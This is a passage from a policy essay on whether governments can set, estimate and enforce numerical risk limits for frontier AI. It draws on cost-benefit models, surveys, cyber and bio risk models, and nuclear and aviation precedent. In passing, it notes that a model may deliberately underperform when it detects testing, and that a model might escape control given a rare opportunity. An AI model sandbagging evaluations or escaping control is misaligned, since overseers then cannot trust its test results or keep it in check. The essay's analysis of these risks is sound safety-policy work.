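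| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because its value does not fall as people grow richer. Jones discounts the value of future years by 1% a year, on top of the 1% yearly chance of dying. Together, these make a lifetime worth 50 times its first year (1 ÷ 2%). Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 times (1 ÷ 1.5%). Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, people who cared only about their own survival would accept up to a 25% risk of immediate death for the longer life.

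Even the lowest figure in the table, 1.9%, is about two million times Russell's proposed yearly limit of 1 in 100 million. One reason is that, in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would justify a stricter limit. However, giving more weight to future generations does not always make the limit stricter. If AI also lengthens life, those generations benefit too, and in one of Jones's cases the acceptable risk rises above 90%.

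Fischhoff's objection also applies here, because the basic model offers only a choice between adopting AI and doing without it. If a specialised medical system could halve the death rate with almost no risk of extinction, longer life would no longer be a reason to risk a more dangerous general system. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until it is safer. A blog post that extends his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, adds a pause as an option. Its calculations, which were corrected for a coding error in August 2025, favour a pause in some cases.

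Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Allowing for uncertainty about how well the spending would work, he finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if he places no value on future generations. A 4.9% risk that is worth taking when the only alternative is no AI may therefore be unacceptable when society can afford to reduce it.

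Cost-benefit analysis cannot give a government a reliable risk limit while its results range from 1.9% to 57% for the same increase in growth. It is useful for identifying the assumptions behind the disagreement. Officials who want a looser limit would have to argue openly that extra income will remain valuable to rich people, or that AI will greatly lengthen life and no safer alternative could do the same.

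### Asking the public

Some of those assumptions are about values, and the public can be asked about them. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. The main finding, in Noetel's summary, is that 94% expect AI systems to "meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation", though the article does not give the exact wording of the question. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

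Noetel says that commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, a risk of 1 in 30 million per flight, and that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier by expert forecasters' estimates and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. He does not show the calculation, but 4,000 times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, which matches his comparison to five Dreamliners crashing every day with about 330 people on each. He is therefore comparing expected deaths per year.

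Both multiples can be roughly reproduced from the 2022 forecasting tournament whose extinction estimates appeared earlier. The forecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and a further 1.75% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The experts' figures were 3% and 9%. Assuming that the smaller catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of eight billion people, and spreading the deaths over 75 years:

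Forecasters: 0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 800 million = 44 million deaths, or about 590,000 a year

Experts: 3% × 8 billion + 9% × 800 million = 312 million deaths, or about 4.2 million a year

Dividing by 150 gives about 3,900 and 28,000. If Noetel calculated the multiples this way, more than two-thirds of the forecasters' total comes from their estimated probability of extinction, the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor consider baseless. The comparison is also between deaths that happen every year and deaths in a disaster that will probably never happen.

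The 94% were probably not choosing a particular number, because "as safe as flying" can mean very different things for AI. If it means 150 expected deaths a year worldwide, the limit on extinction risk would be about 1 in 53 million per year. If it means a 1 in 30 million risk of death each time someone uses AI, a hypothetical three billion conversations a day would allow 100 deaths a day, more than 200 times as many as under the first reading.

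People who name a familiar standard may also not have considered what society would have to give up to meet it. Noetel's other questions help to test this because they asked respondents to weigh safety against other benefits. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would accept it, and everybody answered both questions, then at least 44% of respondents wanted aviation-level safety but would also take a 1% risk of catastrophe for those benefits. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, a 1% risk would mean eight million expected deaths, more than 50,000 years of airline deaths.

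Many respondents were nevertheless willing to give up a lot for safety. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. These respondents might still find a 0.5% risk unacceptable, since it was only the better of two options. The survey is good evidence that Australians want much more caution, but not that they have chosen aviation's limit and accepted the sacrifices needed to meet it.

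Other polling has found similar results. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that in the latest poll by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, 65% of Australians said AI's potential risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. A government could use such results to justify a stricter limit than industry wants, but it would need to ask different questions to find out how strict the limit should be.

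The public may also not want its own government to be in charge. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts whether companies, national governments or international bodies should manage most of the risks from advanced AI (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). More than half of each group chose international bodies, an option that included treaties and non-governmental organisations. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose companies, so fewer voters chose national governments than companies.

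The result is only indirect evidence about thresholds, because managing risks could mean testing models or responding to accidents as well as deciding how much risk to accept. Respondents also had to choose one answer, so they could not ask for international limits that national governments enforce. The voters came from an online panel, and fewer than 2% of the 8,000 experts the team emailed took part. Still, if a government sets a limit alone, voters may not see it as the natural body to do so.

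### A sequence a government could follow

Each procedure has strengths the others lack, so a government could combine them and correct the result with experience. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did this after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In response to a presidential commission's investigation of the accident, the NRC promised an explicit policy on safety and its cost. It held two public workshops in 1981, published draft safety goals in February 1982, and held four public meetings that year.

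In March 1983 the NRC adopted the goals for a two-year trial. Its staff would test them, but the goals would play no part in licensing, and plant operators would not have to produce new risk estimates. In the final policy of August 1986, the NRC narrowed the area covered by its cancer objective and removed both the numeric objective for core melt and the guideline on how much to spend to prevent a given dose of radiation. The trial therefore let the NRC change the goals before anyone had to rely on them.

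A government could begin its own consultation on AI by asking people to choose between, for example, releasing a model now with a stated risk and stated medical benefits and waiting five years for a lower risk. Organisers could describe the same risk to some participants as a probability and to others as expected deaths. If the two groups gave very different answers, officials would know not to infer a precise limit from either. Participants would need time and briefing, which an ordinary opinion poll does not provide.

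The government would then publish a provisional figure and its reasons. For a disaster that kills 1,000 people, it could start from the range that other industries use and adjust it based on the consultation. It would also have to decide whether blocking a safe model is worse than allowing a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues point out that more concern about dangerous releases justifies a stricter limit, while more concern about lost benefits justifies a looser one.

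During the trial, developers and a public body could separately estimate the risk of each new model, but officials would not use the limit to decide whether a developer may release it. They would learn how far the estimates differ and which models the limit would have blocked. They could then change the limit's value, its unit or the harms it covers. New safeguards would also be a reason to revise the limit, since they give society safer options.

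The nuclear precedent differs from AI in an important way, because American reactors already had to meet detailed licensing rules, so the trial left no gap in protection. Frontier AI has far fewer such rules, and developers could release several generations of models in seven years, the time between Three Mile Island and the final safety goals. A trial for AI would need to be shorter, with binding capability thresholds and required safeguards in force from the start. The law should also specify what happens when the trial ends. Developers who disliked the provisional figure would gain from delay if it lapsed unless legislators renewed it, but they would have a reason to help improve it if it took effect unless legislators changed it.

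## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

A trial of a provisional limit would be of little use unless developers and officials could estimate a model's risk closely enough to compare it with the limit. They could count past incidents, build risk models or ask experts for a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these methods works for extinction, but there is far better evidence on some other harms. Even an estimate that may be ten times too high or too low would show that a model exceeds the limit if the estimate were a thousand times the limit, though not if it were only twice the limit.

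### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe every year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance that n years pass without a catastrophe is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

To show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below p, the record has to be so long that a system with a yearly probability of p would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is about 3, so

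n ≈ 3/p

Showing that AI systems meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. One catastrophe in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 system-years.

| Yearly limit | System-years without a catastrophe, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's figure for extinction) | 300 million |

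Frontier AI has no comparable record. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about 53%. This calculation also assumes that the yearly probability stayed constant, although developers have replaced their models with far more capable ones.

Running many copies of a model doesn't shorten the time needed to show that it meets a risk limit. Suppose the limit for a model is 1 in 10,000 per year and its developer runs 100,000 copies. If every copy contributes equally, each may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in a billion, which takes 3 billion copy-years to show. With 100,000 copies, that is 30,000 years, as long as it would take with one copy. The copies also share flaws, so watching them handle ordinary requests is poor evidence of what they would do with a rare opportunity to escape control.

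Computer scientists faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered limits such as one failure in a billion hours. Proving by testing that software meets that limit would take about 340,000 aircraft-years without a failure. They also examined designs in which several separately written programs check each other. Engineers can multiply the programs' failure rates only if the programs fail independently, and testing for independence takes about as long as testing the whole system.

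The same difficulty applies to layers of AI safeguards. Suppose a model's refusal training and a separate monitor each miss at most one dangerous request in 100. About 300 tests of each safeguard without a miss would support that rate. If the two fail independently, at most 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. But one clever prompt might defeat both, and testers who could not assume independence would need about 30,000 tests of the two together, with no request getting past both, to support the combined rate.

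*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concludes that someone who starts with no strong view about a program, and watches it run for a year without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for another year without failing. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program works, and there is little of this for frontier AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can assess a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates.

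### From small incidents to large ones

Analysts can use data on smaller incidents of the same kind as a catastrophe if those incidents are common. Cybercrime is the best example. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Victims report only part of their losses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for spending on cybersecurity.

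Nobody can measure how much AI adds to losses from a total like this. If a new model caused an extra $1 billion of damage a year, the total would rise by about 0.2%, which would be undetectable because estimates of the total vary tenfold.

Estimating the probability of rare catastrophes from common losses also requires an assumption about how much rarer larger attacks are. Suppose, hypothetically, that one AI-assisted attack a year does at least $10 million of damage. If frequency falls in inverse proportion to size, an attack at least a thousand times as large happens about once in 1,000 years. If frequency falls in inverse proportion to size raised to the power of 1.5, it happens about once in 32,000 years. Records of small attacks help analysts choose between these assumptions, but the largest attacks may work differently, for example by disabling a power grid instead of extorting one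 company.

Anterola and colleagues put the number of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so analysts have no data for checking estimates of how often attacks are attempted, how likely they are to succeed or how many people they would kill. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of attacks sets only a loose upper bound on their probability. Thirty years without an attack would show only that the yearly chance is below about 10%.

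### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Where there are too few records, analysts can divide a disaster into steps and estimate each one. The most detailed attempt for AI is SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), which presents nine risk models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

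The starting figures, for attacks made without AI, came from threat reports and past cases. Experts then estimated how each factor would change once an AI system could solve particular problems on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists SaferAI approached agreed to take part. They gave ranges as well as best guesses, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. One risk model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, could require 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight risk models, SaferAI relied on estimates from a language model playing five imaginary experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

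With the AI systems of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models. It fell in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the starting figures, which lowered the average.

SaferAI could compare real and simulated experts only on the ransomware model for smaller businesses. For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates were not entirely consistent. One expert's figure for the number of attackers with AI was a third of the starting figure without it.

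The human experts' average total was also higher than three-quarters of the simulated values, because a few very high values raised it. The choice between the average and the median could therefore determine whether the estimated risk exceeds a threshold here too.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. One specialist reviewed the simulated estimates for implausible values, but nobody has yet checked the totals against later losses. The models also leave out new defences and AI companies' own safeguards, and experts struggle to account for rare, extreme damage when they estimate an average.

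Analysts can at least check their cybercrime estimates against actual losses. The best AI systems solved about 55% of Cybench's problems when SaferAI ran its study, and about 93% by mid-2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. If a risk model predicts that such systems will increase damage tenfold, but actual losses barely change, its builders will know that at least one input is badly wrong.

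### A verdict that survives a tenfold error

Anterola and colleagues use a similar model to estimate what would happen if the public had unrestricted access to a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They start from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. With so few attempts, GPT-5.5's two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

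They estimate the extra damage at $67.9 billion a year and compare it with a benchmark of $1 billion, borrowed from a Californian law. If worldwide losses are $100 billion rather than $500 billion, the extra damage falls to about $13.6 billion. If defenders' own AI also stops all the extra damage from simple attacks such as phishing, about $3.7 billion remains. That is still above the benchmark, even though the baseline alone has a tenfold range.

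The result is weaker for restricted access. The developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level, and whether it could do so depends on how well identity checks and monitoring work. Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of how well either works and used their own assumptions.

They also chose the number of extra attacks themselves, and the tenfold range does not cover errors in that choice. The benchmark also fits the estimate poorly, because the Californian law counts damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones. The calculation is a reasonable argument for restricting access if the government wants to limit total yearly damage, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of one enormous attack.

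### Broad bands and missing scenarios

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that analysts cannot calculate precise probabilities for many AI risks. Their method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace the sequences of events that lead to an accident. Assessors work forward from what a system can do and backward from possible harms, and record their evidence and assumptions in a workbook. They then place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, which span orders of magnitude. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is

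P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Ranges reflect uncertainty better than single figures, but multiplying them can produce a range too wide to use. Suppose an estimate multiplies three probabilities, which lie between 0.1 and 1, between 0.001 and 0.01, and between 0.01 and 0.1. Their product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, so the risk could be a hundred times below a limit of 1 in 10,000 or ten times above it. The extremes are unlikely unless the assessor has overestimated all three probabilities or underestimated all three.

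The total will also be too low if the assessors have missed a scenario. Suppose the listed scenarios add up to 0.5 in 10,000, and unlisted ones could add up to 2 in 10,000. The assessors then cannot show that the total is below 1 in 10,000, however carefully they refine their estimates for the listed scenarios.

Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on prompts, connected tools and the products that other companies build on them. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and existing standards offer limited help because most were written for narrower AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a topic may have few known problems because researchers have not explored it enough to find them.

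Anterola and colleagues laid out six stages for biological weapons, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and concluded that they could not set a defensible threshold. Most tests cover the stages that depend on information, where AI already helps a great deal. Good tests are scarce for the main barriers, which are obtaining materials, acquiring practical laboratory skill and delivering the weapon.

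Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores for laboratory plans 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just under the twofold increase that the company had set as a signal. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so a result could easily fall on either side of the signal by chance. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and a model may deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

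Anterola and colleagues did not try to model the harm from AI that automates AI research, because it has no precedent. Instead, they propose that a model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months. Observers could measure this speedup, but the measurement would not show how likely a catastrophe is.

### Asking experts for the answer

Researchers can also skip the steps and ask experts for the final probability. The best-known attempt, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, covered 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

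The question had no end date, but if the risk is spread over a century, the median answer is about 1 in 2,000 per year and the mean about 1 in 570. The wording also affected the answers. Among other respondents, who were asked about extinction through humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any means.

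O'Donovan and colleagues object to the survey's approach, which they say treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their criticism is fair if someone presents 5% as a measurement. The survey is still good evidence that many researchers did not consider the chance of extinction negligible.

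Kestin and Soares show how easily such estimates can change. They polled the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 where Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superintelligent AI would cause extinction. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median estimate among 89 people rose from 50% to 70%. The respondents were volunteers at an event with an alarming title, and most of them did not change their answers. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

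The poll also could not distinguish between small probabilities. Its lowest answer was "under 5%", which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5%, so a respondent's estimate of 1 in 100 million would have entered the average as 1 in 40.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Forecasts are more useful to a regulator when they concern a defined event and compare policies. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

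| Situation | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| The same, with screening of DNA orders and well-protected closed models | 0.4% |

Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but tests for the study found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Their predicted dates, the only part of the forecast that could be checked, were therefore far too late. This error does not show whether their probabilities are too high or too low, since someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still understand epidemics well.

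The probabilities are almost impossible to check, because even if the chance of such an epidemic were 0.3% a year, there would be an 86% chance of seeing none in 50 years.

The forecasts are nevertheless far above any limit borrowed from industry. The loosest limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000 per year. If the limit falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, it is 1 in a million per year for 100,000 deaths. The forecast rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 12,000 times that limit. With the safeguards, the remaining rise of 0.1 percentage points is still 1,000 times the limit, although rounding makes this small difference uncertain. The forecasts also cover all AI systems together, not a single model.

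### Making insurers estimate AI disasters

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government draw on insurers' experience of estimating rare losses by copying, for AI, an exercise from its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and all but the smallest insurers in the market must estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. One modelled attack on nuclear plants produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

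A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability. An AI exercise copied directly from the terrorism exercise would estimate only what a disaster would cost if it happened. Officials could use those estimates to define severity, but they would have no probability to compare with a limit.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Repeating the process would gradually add disasters that nobody had previously imagined. The underwriters would also have to put numbers on stories that sound frightening but need many unlikely steps.

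Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster, unlike most terrorist attacks, could be global and set off other disasters. They reply that insurers already estimate similar losses from other causes, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001. The first point is persuasive evidence that the losses from an AI disaster can be estimated. The revival of terrorism insurance is weaker evidence that the probability can be estimated, because the federal government pays most of the cost of an extreme attack, so insurers can sell cover without knowing how likely such an attack is.

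Underwriters are usually careful because their company loses money if they are wrong. An insurer that estimates the probability of a hypothetical disaster without selling a policy doesn't take that risk. The prices of actual policies would be better evidence, but insurers sell few of them. EconoFact reports that insurers often lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity.

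Even real insurance prices would be a poor guide to very small probabilities. A policy that pays $1 billion if an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 occurs has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If the insurer adds $900,000 for expenses, profit and the risk that its estimate is wrong, the price is $1 million, which is the expected cost of covering a 1 in 1,000 event. A price for insurance against extinction would mean nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

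### Where an estimate could settle the question

The quality of the evidence falls as the disaster gets larger, while the proposed limits get stricter.

| Harm | Best evidence | Main uncertainty | What an estimate could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage from cybercrime | Risk models tied to recorded losses | About tenfold in the baseline, and possibly more than tenfold in AI's effect | Whether to restrict a model whose estimated damage is far above the limit |
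| An epidemic killing 100,000 | Expert forecasts | Almost no past attacks to check against | Whether dangerous capabilities need safeguards |
| Extinction | Surveys and forecasting tournaments | Medians from 0.38% to 5%, with no way to check them | Nothing for people who distrust the forecasts |

A single cyberattack that kills 1,000 people falls between the first two rows. Analysts can extrapolate from many smaller attacks, but their estimate depends on how they extrapolate.

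In all these cases, as in the earlier worked example, showing that a risk is too high is easier than showing that it is low enough. A weak model might easily meet the threshold because it cannot perform the steps an attack requires. Whether a highly capable model with good safeguards meets it depends on how often the safeguards fail against determined attackers, and developers rarely know this to within a factor of ten.

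For extinction, the most extreme case, the lowest median in the table comes from the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. It is equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is 5,000 times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. If the forecasts are even roughly right, AI as a whole exceeds the limit. The size of the gap does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because an estimate with no sound basis can be wrong by any amount. No method described here could show that a particular model meets the limit.

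Comparisons between policies are more reliable than the probabilities behind them. In the epidemic forecasts, safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds (1.1 of 1.2 percentage points). That share would be the same if the experts had overstated all three probabilities tenfold. A government could therefore reasonably use the forecasts to choose DNA screening over a less effective measure, even if it did not trust them enough to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

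## Whether a regulator can enforce a number it cannot measure

Nuclear and aviation regulators also set limits far below anything a test can confirm. They use these limits to write more concrete rules and check that companies follow those rules, but they rarely enforce the limits directly.

### How nuclear and aviation regulators check compliance

The American nuclear safety goals guide the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) rules but are not licence conditions. When staff were revising the goals in 1998, the commissioners warned them against "too many quantitative guidelines" (NRC, 1999).

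The numbers that do bind operators are easier to check. For example, an applicant must analyse specified accidents and design the plant to keep radiation doses within a reference value of 25 rem. The NRC calls this value a design tool, not an acceptable dose. Engineers can calculate the dose from one specified accident much more reliably than the probability of every possible accident.

Part 53, a new licensing route that the NRC issued in March 2026, gives probability a larger role. Applicants propose their own overall risk measure and a target for it, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. During the consultation, one commenter asked for a set of acceptable risk numbers. The NRC (2026) declined, and told other commenters that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough'". The law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that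 the targets are not "a real-time requirement that must be continuously demonstrated by the licensee". Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that the rule therefore leaves applicants without a clear definition of "safe enough".

The NRC can allow this flexibility because it has many other requirements and decades of experience. An AI regulator that let developers propose their own measure of risk would have far fewer other requirements and far less experience to rely on if the measure proved poor.

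Aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours, but they do not use a failure probability for software. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, instead has five levels based on how bad a failure would be. At the strictest level, developers trace the code to written requirements, have someone else check much of the work, and test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. An inspector can confirm that they did all this, but not that the program will fail less than once in a billion hours. AI developers could not simply copy the standard, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which nobody wrote to meet a requirement.

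British nuclear operators use a safety case to argue that they have met the ALARP duty. Behrens and Özcan explain that the regulator reviews the case and that the operator updates it regularly and after significant changes to the plant. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a company prosecuted for breaching the duty has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This is fairer than requiring it to prove a tiny probability, because the company can show which measures were available and what they would have cost.

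### What a one-in-a-billion figure proves

Airliners seem to be about as reliable as their manufacturers predict, even though no practical test could confirm the predictions in advance. Downer (2017), a sociologist of technology, tries to explain why in *The Aviation Paradox*. Officially, engineers test components and then calculate how likely a component and its backups are to fail together. Downer argues that both steps depend on too many uncertain judgements to support the extremely low failure rates predicted. For example, engineers test whether an engine can survive hitting a bird by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, and experts still dispute the right type, number and speed of birds. A second engine is also a less reliable backup than the calculation implies, because a flock of birds can hit both engines at once.

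Downer argues that, in practice, regulators judge a new airliner by the record of earlier ones. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and put electronic flight controls in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also learn from crashes. After two Comet airliners crashed in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the corners of the square windows had caused cracks that pressure tests had missed, so airliners now have rounded windows.

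Concorde was a much more radical design, and Downer considers it an exception that supports his explanation. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, and Downer concludes from this that regulators were wrong about its safety. One crash is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. But Concorde illustrates his wider point, because 50,000 flights were too few to confirm a very low predicted rate.

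Nuclear regulators have even less experience to draw on. Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that reactors are too few and too varied for anyone to check their predicted failure rates against their record. Westinghouse estimated that its AP1000 reactor would melt down once in 2.4 million years. The estimate relied partly on a new emergency cooling system that uses gravity and convection instead of powered pumps. Engineers had less operating experience with this system than with older ones.

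Downer and Ramana argue that anyone who claims such a low probability is also claiming near-certainty about the models and tests behind it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AP1000 analysis is badly wrong and that the true figure is 1 in 10,000 per year. This possibility alone adds one in a million to the yearly risk:

1% × 1/10,000 + 99% × 1/2,400,000 = about 1 in 700,000

The overall risk is more than three times the official estimate. Lowering the official estimate further could not bring the overall risk below 1 in a million unless engineers also became more confident in the analysis. This is a serious problem for a limit of 1 in 100 million and a much smaller one for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

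There is some evidence that early estimates of reactor risk were too low. The US National Academies note that one well-known study put the median probability of a core melt at 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, but the Three Mile Island reactor melted after plants of its general type had run for only about 700 reactor-years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a melt that early would have been only about 3%. However, the reactor differed from those in the study, and a single accident could be bad luck.

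Frontier AI resembles Concorde more than an ordinary airliner, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. A regulator could create a more useful record by limiting how much more capable each new model may be than one already in use for years. This would slow development considerably, and years of ordinary use would still reveal little about rare disasters. Aviation also became safe partly because people learned from crashes, which is not an acceptable way to learn about a catastrophe that kills thousands.

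### Ways to get under the limit

A developer whose model is close to the limit has many ways to produce a passing estimate. In the earlier worked example, the limit was an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the invented system passed at 0.9 in 10,000. Suppose that was the developer's own estimate, and that an impartial analyst with all the facts would expect six attempted attacks a year instead of five. The analyst would also put the chance of success with the system at 12 in 100,000 instead of 10, and expect safeguards to remove three-quarters of the increase instead of four-fifths. Without the system, both still put the chance at 1 in 100,000. The two estimates of the added risk are:

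Developer: 5 × (10 − 1) × 1/5 = 9 in 100,000, or 0.9 in 10,000

Analyst: 6 × (12 − 1) × 1/4 = 16.5 in 100,000, or 1.65 in 10,000

Each of the developer's assumptions is only slightly favourable, and its staff may believe all of them. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the results they want "with an added veneer of plausibility".

The developer could also accept the analyst's figures and still pass, by splitting the risk or changing the baseline.

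| What the developer does | Added risk it reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the analyst's estimate | 1.65 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Makes slightly favourable assumptions | 0.9 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Splits the system into two products with equal risks | 0.83 in 10,000 each | Both pass |
| Counts a rival's model as part of the baseline | 0.45 in 10,000 | Passes |

The last row assumes the rival's model has already raised an attacker's chance of success to 3 in 100,000. The new system, with its safeguards, raises it to 3.75 in 100,000, so it adds little. If later developers each added a little more, the total chance would keep rising.

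Careful drafting can prevent the last two tricks. The law could apply one limit to everything a developer offers, and fix the baseline as the risk in a particular year before the models existed. But a fixed baseline can overstate how much blocking a system would reduce risk. If attackers can freely use the rival's model, blocking the new system lowers the risk by only 0.45 in 10,000, although the law counts 1.65 in 10,000 against it. The government would also have to restrict the rival's model to get the full reduction.

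Favourable assumptions are harder to prevent, and a precise trigger can have side effects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) draft of Part 53 would have required a new review if a change at a reactor reduced certain safety margins by 25%. One commenter warned that this could discourage operators from claiming or building in extra margin. The NRC agreed that a specific figure might cause problems, revised the rule and left the details to guidance.

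Regulators also depend on developers for information, as the American aviation regulator did when Boeing withheld facts about its flight control feature. They can check some claims themselves if they have access to the system. In the example, the developer says one-fifth of attackers' attempts to get help pass its safeguards, while the true share is one-quarter. About 600 independent tests would expose this difference nine times out of ten. But the tests would have to resemble what real attackers do, and engineers have the same problem with the bird cannon. A regulator also can't run a test to find out how many groups are planning an attack.

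### Testing the remedies on one release

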